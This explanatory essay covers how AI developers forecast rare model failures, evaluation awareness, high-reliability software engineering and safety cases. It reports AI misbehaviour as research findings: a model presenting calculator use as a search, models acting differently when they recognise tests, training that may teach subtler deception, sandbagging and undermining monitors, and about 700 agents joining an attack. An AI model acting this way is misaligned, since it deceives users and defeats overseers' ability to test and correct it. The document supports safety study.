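Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make tests resemble real use as closely as possible. They took conversations with an existing ChatGPT model, removed identifying details, deleted the model's last reply and had a new model write another. An automated grader counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or deceiving the user about tools. After the new model's release, they compared the predicted rates with those in real traffic. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

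OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a strong correlation between predicted and actual rates (0.91 on a logarithmic scale), with a median error of a factor of 1.5. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. It concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The researchers attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real software environments, which engineers may be able to reduce.

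Williams and colleagues found no evidence that their simulation predicted GPT-5.4's rates better on average than assuming each rate would match the previous model's. But the simulation did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and these are the categories a developer most needs to know about.

For catastrophic failures, the main limitation is the number of conversations sampled. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a behaviour would still occur 5,000 times in a billion messages. If a failure happens once in ten million conversations, a sample of one million has about a 10% chance of containing it. OpenAI therefore still recommends adversarial tests, in which people or programs actively look for failures.

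In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate rare behaviour without waiting for it to appear. They measured how likely each test question was to produce a harmful answer, even if the model usually refused to answer. They then used the riskiest questions in a small sample to predict how risky the worst question in a much larger sample would be.

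The researchers converted each question's probability *p* of producing a harmful answer into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of questions scoring above ψ falls roughly in a straight line as ψ rises. The researchers fitted this line to the ten highest scores and extended it. When they used 900 questions to predict the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes less computation than measuring the chance of any useful answer. The researchers also assumed that later questions would come from the same source as the test questions, so the forecasts do not cover attackers who adapt.

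*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling to estimate the chance that a model will give a harmful answer to a particular question. The researchers alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, then weight each answer to correct for the difference. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to produce a particular answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of an occurrence. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, while 500 ordinary samples would most likely include no harmful answers.

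In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of a rare event by splitting it into a series of less rare ones. They generate prompts, keep those that produce the most extreme responses, vary them, and repeat with a higher threshold. If a tenth of the prompts pass at each of four stages, the final event has a probability of 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. They tested ten openly available models, along with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and needed as few as 200 evaluations per estimate.

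The study examined very long and repetitive answers, which waste computing power but are not catastrophic. The prompts came from a mathematical procedure based on another model's vocabulary, so the estimates are useful for comparing models but do not show how often real users would see such answers.

These methods need fewer tests because they link the rare failure to something more common, such as milder failures, less risky questions or an unsafe version of the model. Some design faults have no such link. If the shutdown computer has the wrong pressure limit, it works correctly at every pressure below the correct limit, so tests at those pressures don't show what will happen above it. A model that misbehaves only in response to one particular trigger could be equally hard to catch.

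### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, weakens the evidence from even a very large number of tests. Suppose a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and recognises 95% of them. Of 30,000 tests without a failure, only 1,500 would be evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. By the 3/*p* rule, they would support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 500, instead of below 1 in 10,000.

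OpenAI measured evaluation awareness by asking models to classify conversations as real use or tests. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of simulated traffic as tests. It gave that label to almost 100% of traditional tests, such as the programming benchmark SWE-Bench. OpenAI also searched the models' written reasoning for remarks about being tested or overseen, and again found similar rates in real and simulated traffic.

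Replaying real conversations seems to remove most of the clues that reveal a test, at least for this model. But recognising a test when asked is different from changing behaviour because of it, and SWE-Bench measures programming skill, not safety. The figures come from GPT-5.2, which is older than OpenAI's Astra, and a more capable model might notice smaller clues.

Agents are harder to test realistically because they act on files, websites and other systems that keep changing. Letting an untested agent repeat its work on live systems could also be dangerous. OpenAI had another model imitate the tools' responses, using the original records and a copy of the code the agent had been working on. Without this information, a model acting as a judge could easily tell the simulated sessions from real ones. With it, the judge was fooled 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.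 OpenAI used 120,000 records of its employees' work with GPT-5.4 agents to simulate how GPT-5.5 would be used internally.

This approach depends on records of similar situations. If developers want to know whether a model would cause a catastrophe if given a rare opportunity, they have few or no real examples to replay. They have to invent the situation, and the model may detect that it is artificial.

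### Evident and hidden failures

MIRI's essay by a former refinery engineer distinguishes evident failures, which people notice in normal operation, from hidden ones, which they don't. A driver soon notices a flat tyre, but may not discover that the spare is flat until they need it. In a refinery, a large leak is usually evident, while a rarely used valve can stay stuck for months without anyone knowing. Evident failures can still kill people, but if they are not catastrophic, operators can investigate and repair them. Hidden failures make other problems worse because they often affect equipment needed only in an emergency.

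Safety tests are meant to reveal a model's hidden failures. In a honeypot test, for example, developers stage a situation in which the model could gain something by deceiving them. If the model deceives them, they learn about the problem before it causes harm.

The essay argues that training a model until it passes a test for deception can teach it to deceive more skilfully. Training rewards the model for passing, and it can pass either because it no longer tends to deceive or because it has learned to recognise the test. The score is the same in both cases. If the model has learned to recognise the test, the developers have hidden the failure and can no longer use that test to detect it.

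The essay argues this without an experiment to show how often it happens. OpenAI's measurements make it more plausible, since a model that can recognise tests has the ability this requires. They don't show that training on safety tests encourages a model to use that ability.

Developers can hardly leave a known failure unfixed, but they can keep some tests out of training and use them only to check the fix. If the model passes the tests it trained on but fails the others, the fix was superficial. If it passes both, the developers have better evidence that the fix worked, though a model that has learned to recognise when it is being tested could also pass the unseen tests.

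## Building software with very few faults

No feasible amount of testing can show that flight software is reliable enough, so its developers try to leave almost no faults in it and collect evidence that they have succeeded. The aviation standard DO-178C is strictest at level A, which covers software whose failure could contribute to a catastrophe. An invented requirement for an airliner can illustrate how level A work differs from what an ordinary commercial team would do.

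### One requirement from start to finish

Ground spoilers are panels that rise from the wings after touchdown to reduce lift, so that the wheels grip the runway. The aircraft could crash if they rose fully in flight, so their software belongs at level A. Suppose the spoilers must rise when the pilot has armed them and the main wheels are either carrying weight or spinning.

The developers break this down into requirements detailed enough to program from, such as the speed at which a wheel counts as spinning. They number each requirement and record which lines of code implement it and which tests check it, a practice called traceability. Reviewers follow these links from the requirements to the code to find any requirement that nobody implemented, and from the code back to the requirements to find any function that nobody asked for.

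According to Bloomfield and Rushby, verification has to establish that the specification captures the requirements, that the code follows the specification, and that anything else in the program has no unacceptable effect. For example, a team that installs a whole library to get a few trigonometric functions has to show that the rest of it is harmless. The code that brought down Ariane 5 belonged to a function that the launcher no longer needed after lift-off.

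A commercial team usually writes a ticket, a short description of the feature, and mentions its number when saving the code. This partly traces the code to its purpose, but few teams check that every line of code has a reason or that every ticket has a test.

At level A, someone other than the author then reviews the requirements, code and tests and records the results. The reviewer might ask what the program should do if a wheel-speed sensor fails. In a commercial team, a colleague often reads each change before it is added to the main program, but may have no detailed requirement to compare it with.

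Both kinds of team use static analysis. Commercial tools mostly look for likely mistakes, and their makers accept missing some to limit false alarms. Other tools analyze every possible run of the program. In 2003, researchers used one called Astrée to prove that 132,000 lines of flight-control code for the Airbus A340 could not divide by zero, cause a numeric overflow or make certain similar errors.

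The spoiler program also has to finish its calculation in time. Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, compare two ways of estimating its longest running time. Engineers can measure many runs, but the longest one they see may be shorter than the true maximum. They can also calculate an upper limit from models of the code and the processor. If the models are right, no run will exceed that limit, but on modern processors it can be far above the true maximum. Engineers who want a guaranteed limit therefore have to accept simpler software and unused computing power.

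Finally, the developers write tests from the requirements, including tests with faulty sensor readings, and measure which parts of the code the tests run. If some code never runs, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the code shouldn't be there. Commercial teams often measure this too, but many accept coverage well below 100%.

### Testing a decision with three conditions

Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). In the spoiler program, "armed", "weight on wheels" and "wheels spinning" are conditions, and the program combines them into a decision:

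extend = armed AND (weight on wheels OR wheels spinning)

Under MC/DC, the tests have to make every condition and every decision come out both true and false. They also have to show that each condition can change the decision on its own. Four tests are enough here:

| Test | Armed | Weight on wheels | Wheels spinning | Spoilers extend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
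| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the pilot has armed the spoilers, tests 1 and 3 only in whether there is weight on the wheels, and tests 3 and 4 only in whether the wheels are spinning. Trying every combination would take eight tests. LDRA, a company that sells testing tools, gives the rule that a decision with *n* conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests under MC/DC and 2ⁿ to try every combination. With ten conditions, MC/DC needs at least 11 tests instead of 1,024.

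At level B, tests 1 and 2 would be enough, because the decision is true in one and false in the other. But if a programmer forgot the wheel-spin condition and wrote "armed AND weight on wheels", the code would pass both tests and fail test 4.

MC/DC can still miss faults. Suppose the programmer made the spoilers extend only when exactly one of the two wheel conditions is true. The program would pass all four tests, but the spoilers would stay down in a normal landing, when the wheels are carrying weight and spinning. Anyone testing the requirement would surely include a normal landing, which is why DO-178C bases tests on requirements and uses coverage to find gaps in those tests. Coverage also cannot reveal a wrong requirement, like the definition of "on the ground" in the Warsaw accident.

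MC/DC is one of the two objectives that level A adds to level B. The other concerns the compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions. If the compiler adds instructions that developers cannot trace to their own code, they must verify those instructions too.

### What the extra work achieves and costs

The Space Shuttle's main flight software is the best-known example of careful programming. A group in Houston, originally part of IBM, wrote it for NASA using detailed specifications, formal reviews and a separate team of testers. In his appendix to the 1986 report on the Challenger accident, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that the final checks had found unexpected errors only about six times. He considered the software checking to be of the highest quality, although he was very critical of other parts of the Shuttle programme.

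Charles Fishman gave later figures in *They Write the Right Stuff*, a 1996 article in Fast Company. The last three versions of the program, each 420,000 lines long, had one known error each, and the last eleven had 17 in total. The group employed 260 people and cost $35 million a year, or about $83 per line of code. A change to let the Shuttle navigate by satellite affected 6,366 lines and had a 2,500-page specification.

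Fishman wrote that a commercial program of similar complexity would have about 5,000 errors, or 12 per 1,000 lines. That is within the 1 to 25 per 1,000 lines that Steve McConnell gives for delivered software in his handbook *Code Complete*. But McConnell also reports about 0.5 per 1,000 lines for Microsoft's released applications in the early 1990s, which would mean 210 errors in a program of the Shuttle's size. The recent Shuttle versions therefore had 200 to 5,000 times fewer known errors than commercial software. The real difference may be smaller, because millions of customers find errors that a few flights a year would not reveal.

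The Shuttle's software sometimes failed. On 10 April 1981, NASA called off the first launch because the backup computer could not synchronise with the four main ones. Earlier changes to the software had created a 1 in 67 chance of this whenever the computers started up. The Shuttle flew two days later. In 1992, a program for calculating the approach to a satellite could not reach an answer because of a mismatch in numerical precision, and engineers on the ground had to work around the problem.

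Even a perfect record would not have shown that the Shuttle's software met an airliner's standard. The Shuttle flights lasted about 1,300 days in total, or roughly 32,000 hours. That many hours without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate was at most about one in 10,000 hours.

Data on the cost of each integrity level are much poorer. In *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, Hayhurst and Veerhusen cite an industry survey in which many developers called MC/DC difficult and its cost exorbitant. They attribute some of the difficulty to a lack of information. Both also contributed to *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (2001), written by specialists from NASA, the FAA, Boeing and Rockwell Collins. In a 2000 study of the attitude-control software for a small scientific satellite, Arnaud Dupuy and Nancy Leveson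 found that MC/DC took about 40% of the total testing time and exposed important errors that functional tests had missed. This is useful evidence that MC/DC finds real faults, but it comes from a single program.

Careful methods may take less effort when the software is small and its purpose is clear. In 2003 the British company Praxis built Tokeneer, an access-control system for the US National Security Agency, using mathematical specification and automated proof. The team wrote almost 10,000 lines in 260 person-days, or 38 lines per person per day, including the time spent on specification and testing. That is a respectable rate even for ordinary software. Independent testers found no errors, though other people later found a few in the published version.

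None of these projects shows how much reliability a developer gains by moving up a level. Rushby (2017) points out that if level A is convincing, the lower levels must be less convincing, and that engineers need a way to measure what is lost.

### Proving that a program is correct

A formal proof covers every possible input, so it can rule out faults that tests miss. Its conclusion depends on the specification and on assumptions about everything outside the proof.

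seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and his colleagues in Australia published a proof that its 8,700 lines of C code do only what a mathematical specification allows. The proof also rules out crashes caused by the code and some common security faults, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. A program called a theorem prover checked each step.

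Writing the kernel took about two person-years. The proof took about 20, nine of which went into tools and methods that other projects could reuse. The researchers found 160 bugs in the C code, only 16 of which had also turned up in testing and use. The proof therefore caught many faults that testing had missed, although the testing was less thorough than level A would require.

The original proof of seL4 assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and about 600 lines of low-level code were correct. Researchers later removed the need to trust the compiler on one type of processor by checking the machine instructions it produced. They also proved that programs running on seL4 cannot read or change one another's data without permission, but that proof does not cover information that leaks through the timing of events.

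Neither a proof nor test coverage can reveal a wrong requirement. Tan (2026) points out in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* that a checker can give a correct verdict against a formal specification that misses part of what people need.

The compiler CompCert allows a comparison between proof and ordinary methods. Xavier Leroy and his colleagues proved that its translation preserves the meaning of a C program, which took about six person-years. Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah then tested CompCert and ten other compilers with millions of randomly generated programs. In 2011 they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed or silently produced wrong instructions at some point.

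The researchers also found a few bugs in CompCert, but these were in a part the proof did not cover or came from an incomplete description of the processor. After Leroy's team fixed them, the researchers spent about six years of processor time looking for other cases where CompCert produced wrong instructions, and found none. This is strong evidence that the proof worked, because the same tests kept finding faults in compilers that experienced teams had maintained for years.

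### From few faults to rare failures

Engineers still have to infer a failure rate from a careful process, and there is little direct evidence to support that inference. *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a report by the US National Research Council, reported a lack of data on how development methods affect dependability. In one of the few direct comparisons, British analysts applied static analysis to already certified software for the C-130J transport aircraft. Andy German reported in 2003 that they found no significant difference in faults between level A and level B. This finding doesn't support the hundredfold difference in the failure rates associated with the two levels, though it doesn't show that level A is useless, since the levels share most of their objectives.

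Littlewood and Rushby answered this problem by changing what the process has to show. Developers who review, trace and analyse a program are looking for faults, and the natural result of such work is confidence that none remain. An assessor can express this as a probability that the program has no faults that matter, and then calculate:

P(failure) = P(program has a fault) × P(failure if it has a fault)

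Littlewood's combination of a complex main system, A, and a simple backup, B, relies on the probability that B has a fault. Burns and Littlewood explain why engineers can safely multiply this by A's probability of failure. Whether B has a fault is already fixed when a demand arrives, so it cannot depend on whether A fails on that demand.

But an assessor does not know either probability exactly, and the two estimates may go wrong together. In the earlier example, A failed on 1 demand in 1,000 and B had a 10% chance of containing a fault, which gave 1 in 10,000 for the pair. Now suppose both estimates come from the same team, and there is a 10% chance that the team did poor work. If it did, A's failure probability is 0.0055 and B's chance of a fault is 55%. If the team worked well, the figures are 0.0005 and 5%. The averages are still 0.001 and 10%, but the combined probability is now:

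0.9 × 0.0005 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.0055 × 0.55 ≈ 1 in 3,100

That is more than three times the original figure. Burns and Littlewood argue that, for missed deadlines, engineers can keep the estimates independent by measuring channel A's running times and calculating channel B's. They assume that the deadlines are right. If a deadline is too long for stable flight, the aircraft may crash even if both channels meet it.

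Bloomfield and Rushby use the same kind of reasoning to explain how a new aircraft can enter service without a billion hours of testing. In the first year, the few aircraft in service might fly 100,000 hours in total. If developers are 95% confident that the software has no faults, 10,000 hours of testing without a failure make it likely that the first year will also pass without one. The first year's record then supports confidence in the second year, and so on.

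In the worst case, "likely" here means a chance of about 96%, which leaves about a 4% chance of a failure in the first year. That is far too high if the failure could destroy an aircraft. To bring the chance of failure below 1 in 1,000, the developers would need to start with nearly 99.9% confidence that the software had no faults. The safety researcher Philip Koopman criticises this approach when it rests only on tests and experience, but accepts it when developers have good prior reasons for confidence. Even then, the first passengers bear more risk than later ones.

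### When nobody writes the behaviour down

Suppose a developer replaced the spoiler formula with a neural network trained on records of thousands of landings. The requirement would stay the same, and so could the tests, but the links between them would be missing, because no particular weight (a number that training adjusts) would mean "armed" or "wheels spinning". FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* gives the example of a network with thousands of weights and explains that nobody can trace them to higher-level requirements.

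Most of the other checks lose their value too. A reviewer could read every weight without learning when the spoilers would extend. The network performs much the same arithmetic for every landing, so a single test could run nearly all of its code. There may also be no readable decisions for testers to check with MC/DC. Nobody could identify the parts that do nothing useful and show that they are harmless. The FAA adds that failure modes analysis is difficult because engineers may not be able to predict a network's abnormal behaviour.

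Researchers can formally prove properties of small neural networks with a few clearly defined inputs. In 2017 Guy Katz and his colleagues proved several properties of an experimental system that advises drones on how to avoid other aircraft, which used 45 networks of 300 artificial neurons each. A frontier AI model is vastly larger, which makes proof harder. To prove that a model will never help someone make a biological weapon, researchers would also have to define "help" mathematically for every possible conversation.

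Bloomfield and Rushby do not think avoiding faults can currently be the main protection for machine learning, and they call proposals for "guaranteed safe AI" speculative. They would treat a model much as engineers have long treated bought-in software of uncertain origin, by limiting what depends on it and surrounding it with components they understand better. A developer can build many of those components with the methods described here. The network controls around a training cluster and the mechanism that stops a model are conventional programs whose requirements people can write down, trace and test.

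### Aviation's unfinished rules for machine learning

Aviation regulators have worked on this problem for years but do not yet have a complete replacement for the missing links. The FAA expects its general rules on aircraft systems to cover AI, but considers its existing guidance on software and complex hardware inadequate for behaviour that comes from training. The FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning warns that developers "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

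The FAA distinguishes between "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, and "learning" AI, which keeps changing. Developers can assess a learned system before it flies and must repeat the assessment for every update. They cannot do this for each version of a system that changes in flight, so the FAA regards learning AI as a subject for research. It wants to gain experience first in small drones, experimental aircraft and functions whose failure would have minor effects.

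The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) explains that developers may be unable to describe a model's behaviour fully by breaking requirements into smaller ones, and that this behaviour is inseparable from the training data. EASA therefore asks for evidence about how developers chose and labelled the data, and whether the data represent the conditions in which the system will work.

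In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply them to particular parts of the industry. In June 2026 EASA published a draft of further guidance, which was open for comment until 12 August. EASA says the draft adds guidance on reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, and on operations with no human user present.

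The technical standard that developers would follow is also late. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, set up a joint committee on AI in 2019. Its standard for machine learning (ED-324 in Europe, ARP6983 in the United States) is meant to cover development from requirements to approval. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) expected to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists it as a draft due on 31 December 2026, with supporting material and a study of reinforcement learning to follow in June 2027.

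Even when these documents are complete, frontier AI developers could not adopt them as they are. Aviation's approach relies on a stated function, known operating conditions and a model that stays fixed between assessments. A general-purpose model lacks at least the first two.

### Would a detailed specification help?

Joshua Achiam, who later became OpenAI's head of mission alignment, argued in 2021 that AI developers could make AI safe by adopting the safety practices of other engineering fields. He called rejecting these practices wholesale one of the "dumbest mistakes" that smart people had ever made. In 2022 he urged researchers to write a specification. He imagined hundreds of pages that set out specific behaviours and error tolerances for each application.

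Steven Byrnes wrote *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* partly in reply. He agrees that AGI will need engineering of this depth, but he doesn't believe a long specification would provide it. At his former company, engineers had not only a specification but also models that predicted a whole device's performance from the tolerances of its components. They designed tests to produce many measurements and compared these with the predictions, so that a surprising result could reveal a gap in their understanding even if the device had passed.

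Nobody has comparable models of how an AI system will behave. Byrnes suggests a useful specification for AGI would probably describe its motivation or disposition instead of its actions, but says he doesn't know how to write or test one. He also doubts that AI companies have the ability, culture, time or even desire to do such work. But he considers these practices the minimum for a system that must work the first time in a new situation.

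One reader broadly agreed with Byrnes but noted that AI companies already write very large specifications for their models, covering requests about medical advice and biological weapons, and that these grow as models become more capable. People who see this approach working today may reasonably doubt an abstract argument that it will stop working. Another reader pointed out that the law already tells people in some detail what they must not do, and that courts deal with its gaps. Byrnes's objection to lists of prohibitions applies to the law too, since nobody knows how to make an AI reliably obey it.

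Byrnes answered the suggestion that developers should aim for high reliability on narrow tasks by comparing language models to a car that works 99.99% of the time on a warm, dry indoor track but may still fail at high speed in cold rain. He accepts that the models can become very reliable in familiar situations, but says they remain weak in strange ones. As evidence, he says nobody has built one that users cannot trick into breaking its rules.

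Another reader hoped that if 99.9% of the AIs in a data centre behaved well, engineers might build a reliable whole from unreliable parts, as they do with computers and institutions. This would work only if the AIs did not go wrong together, but in July 2026 about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the same attack. A more modest proposal was to apply strict engineering to things whose properties people already understand, such as a switch that cuts the power to a data centre. That is feasible now, though someone still has to know when to use the switch.

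In one cloud-computing engineer's experience, each improvement beyond about 99.9% reliability is far more expensive than the one before, and the team also ships fewer features and makes changes more slowly. He expected competitors to overtake any company that made these sacrifices when others did not.

Achiam's proposal would fill a gap, because a developer cannot count failures without first deciding what counts as one. Stated tolerances would also give outsiders a firmer standard than "sufficient" for judging a model. But a specification is only the first step in the process by which aviation developers trace requirements down to code. Trained models lack the next step, and another hundred pages of specification would not supply it. Researchers could begin to develop a substitute by predicting from a model's internal workings how often it will break a particular rule in an unfamiliar situation,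 and then measuring how often it does.

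## The safety case: a written argument that the system is safe enough

The engineers who designed the shutdown system now have a target, a hazard analysis, a design with two separate channels and many test results. Somebody still has to decide whether the plant may start, and this material alone doesn't settle the question. In a safety case, the engineers explain in writing how the material fits together and why it shows that the plant is safe enough. Someone who had no part in the work can then look for weak points.

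A safety case consists of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the vents will open in time". Evidence is something a reader can inspect, such as a test log. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Without the argument, readers have to guess what the engineers thought the tests showed.

### A short case for the shutdown system

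With illustrative figures, the case could fit on one page:

- Main claim: the vessel will burst no more than once in 100,000 years.
  - Claim 1: a demand arises no more than once in ten years. Evidence: operating logs from plants of the same type.
  - Claim 2: physical breakdowns defeat both channels on no more than 51 demands in a million. Evidence: failure records for the valves, sensors and computers, and the checklist score for shared causes.
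  - Claim 3: design faults defeat the system on no more than 49 demands in a million. Evidence: 61,000 simulated demands without a failure.

The argument is that the vessel bursts only if a demand arises and something defeats the system. The engineers can therefore add the two failure probabilities and multiply the sum by the demand rate:

(0.000051 + 0.000049) × 0.1 per year = 1 in 100,000 per year

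The figure in claim 2 is the earlier result for two channels that share 5% of their failures. It leaves a limit of 49 in a million for design faults. By the 3/*p* rule, the engineers need about 61,000 failure-free tests to support that limit with 95% confidence, which would take one test rig about 14 months.

Claim 3 is a good one for a reviewer to challenge, because it assumes that simulated demands resemble real ones. Suppose the team built the simulation from records of the plant's present recipe, and the company later switches to a catalyst that makes the pressure climb twice as fast. The computers would still signal the vents to open at 40 bar, as they did in every test, but the gas might no longer escape in time. The main claim could then be false even though every figure in the safety case stayed the same.

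### Arguing for safety or following a list

Britain formally introduced safety cases in its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). That was eight years after a reactor fire at Windscale spread radioactive material across northern England. Nuclear site operators' licences now require them to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and to use it to identify the limits within which the plant must run. In 1988, an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry, recommended safety cases for the offshore oil industry, and the government made them compulsory in 1992.

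Under safety-case regulation, the regulator sets a goal and the operator has to show how it will meet it. Alternatively, the regulator can write detailed rules and check that operators follow them. DO-178C is closer to this second approach, because a developer of level A software has to meet 71 objectives but doesn't have to argue that they are the right ones. Michael Holloway, a NASA researcher, has reconstructed the unwritten argument behind the standard.

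A list preserves lessons from past accidents, and an inspector can check it quickly. It works best when the next product is much like the last one, because it cannot cover a danger that its writers never encountered. A safety case can deal with a new design, but only an expert can judge it, and a skilful writer can make a weak argument look strong.

### Recorded doubts

People who want to finish a safety case tend to look for evidence in its favour. Bloomfield and Rushby designed a method called Assurance 2.0 partly to counter this. Anyone who doubts a step in the argument can record the doubt as a "defeater", which the team has to answer.

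For the shutdown system, a reviewer might enter "the recipe may change" as a defeater of claim 3. The team could refute it by showing that nobody can change the recipe until the engineers have repeated the tests. They could accept it and fit faster vents. If they considered the danger very small, they could leave it in the case as a residual doubt and explain why they tolerate it. The reviewer can challenge the team's answer too, for example by pointing out that a night manager may approve exceptions. The exchange stays in the case so the next reviewer doesn't have to start again.

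Assurance 2.0 also separates what a team measured from what it concludes. The team recorded that the computers ordered the vents open in 61,000 simulated demands, and concluded that design faults will make the system fail on no more than 49 real demands in a million. To justify that conclusion, the team has to argue that the simulation is realistic, that the rig would have detected a failure and that the plant runs the same version of the software. These assumptions are easy to miss in an ordinary test report.

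Bloomfield and Rushby borrow an idea from the philosophy of science to judge how much a piece of evidence is worth. It supports a claim strongly only if people would be much less likely to see it when the claim is false:

strength = P(evidence if the claim is true) ÷ P(evidence if the claim is false)

Suppose reviewers find nothing wrong in 99% of programs without a dangerous fault and 90% of programs with one. A clean review is then only 1.1 times as likely for a sound program as for a faulty one, so it should hardly change anyone's mind. If 99% of sound programs but only 5% of faulty ones would pass the simulated demands, a pass is about 20 times as likely for a sound program, which makes it much stronger evidence.

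The method has the same limit as a fault tree, because a case contains only the doubts somebody thought of. It also has no effect if nobody reads the case.

### Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft, caught fire over southern Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in the air. It exploded before it could reach an airfield, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems and a project team at the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005.

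Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister the government had asked to review the loss, reported in 2009 that fuel had most probably escaped and ignited on a very hot air duct, in a bay where the crew could not fight a fire. As with MCAS, the danger came from a combination of features, which engineers had introduced in stages. The duct dated from the 1960s. About ten years later they added a cooling system that kept it hot in flight, and about ten years after that they added permanent equipment for refuelling in the air.

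The safety case listed fire in that part of the aircraft as a hazard, but it rated a fuel leak there as improbable and the risk as tolerable, although leaks were a familiar problem in the fleet. Haddon-Cave called the production of the safety case "a story of incompetence, complacency, and cynicism". In his view, careful work would have revealed the danger and prevented the loss of XV230.

Several people could have caught the mistake. BAE had left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified, but at a meeting in 2004 it gave the ministry the impression that the task was complete. The ministry's team had delegated the work to a fairly junior person and accepted what BAE delivered. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading BAE's reports.

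Haddon-Cave's explanation was that almost everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm what they already believed. Anyone who had checked the word "improbable" against the maintenance records could have raised a defeater, but nobody had the job of trying to prove the case wrong.

### Do safety cases make systems safer?

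There is little direct evidence on whether safety cases work. The record in offshore oil is somewhat encouraging, since no accident on the scale of Piper Alpha has happened on a British platform since 1992. But the government had also moved offshore safety to a different regulator and required emergency valves on pipelines, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from safety cases.

Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, argued in 2011 that supporters had not shown that safety cases work. She also argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe will notice the evidence that agrees with them, so she wanted engineers to look for ways in which it is unsafe. Research on real safety arguments gives her some support. In 2006 William Greenwell, John Knight and their colleagues surveyed such arguments and found enough faulty reasoning to classify it into types. Calculating how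 confident to be in an argument doesn't necessarily help, because the proposed methods that Patrick Graydon and Holloway examined in 2017 could produce implausible results.

Feakins and his colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, defend safety cases but accept that a badly made one can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a decision. They think the remedy is to base the safety case on risk management from the start of development until the system goes out of use. Haddon-Cave also wanted to keep safety cases, but he wanted them to be short, easy to understand and written by the people who operate the equipment. He proposed calling them "risk cases" to remind everyone of their purpose, an idea the ministry later rejected.

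In the safety case's favour, an adviser who doesn't read one would probably not read a completed checklist either. The written reasoning also let Haddon-Cave find the exact steps that were wrong. But defenders can't blame every failure on poor execution, because if people under pressure from deadlines and customers often write bad safety cases, that counts against the practice. The sensible conclusion for critical systems is that a safety case makes errors easier to find, but improves safety only when somebody competent is looking for them.

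### From the first proposals to the end of "inability"

Researchers began to adapt the idea to frontier AI in 2024. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorted the possible arguments into four categories. A developer could argue that its AI is unable to cause a catastrophe (thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage), that control measures would prevent one, or that the AI could do serious harm but can be trusted not to. For much more powerful systems, the developer might rely on the judgement of AI advisers that have proved credible.

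*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, but acknowledged that it was largely unclear what such an explanation would look like. The UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research topic that year and has since published templates and sketches.

In 2024, Anthropic also tried to sketch parts of a safety case for a hypothetical model. The model's developers could not rule out that it was able to cause a catastrophe, nor that it could deliberately underperform in tests or undermine monitoring. Anthropic explored arguments based on the model's internal workings, control measures and the incentives in its training, but did not present them as complete safety cases.

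Inability is the easiest of these arguments to make, because a developer can give the model dangerous tasks and show that it fails. The argument holds only until a more capable model arrives. When OpenAI designated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, it could no longer argue that Astra was too weak to do serious harm in that field. A safety case for such a model has to rest on control or trustworthiness, which are both harder to demonstrate.

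### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September 2026, two months after it discovered that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The company said developers should have to produce structured safety documents, ideally safety cases, before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run.

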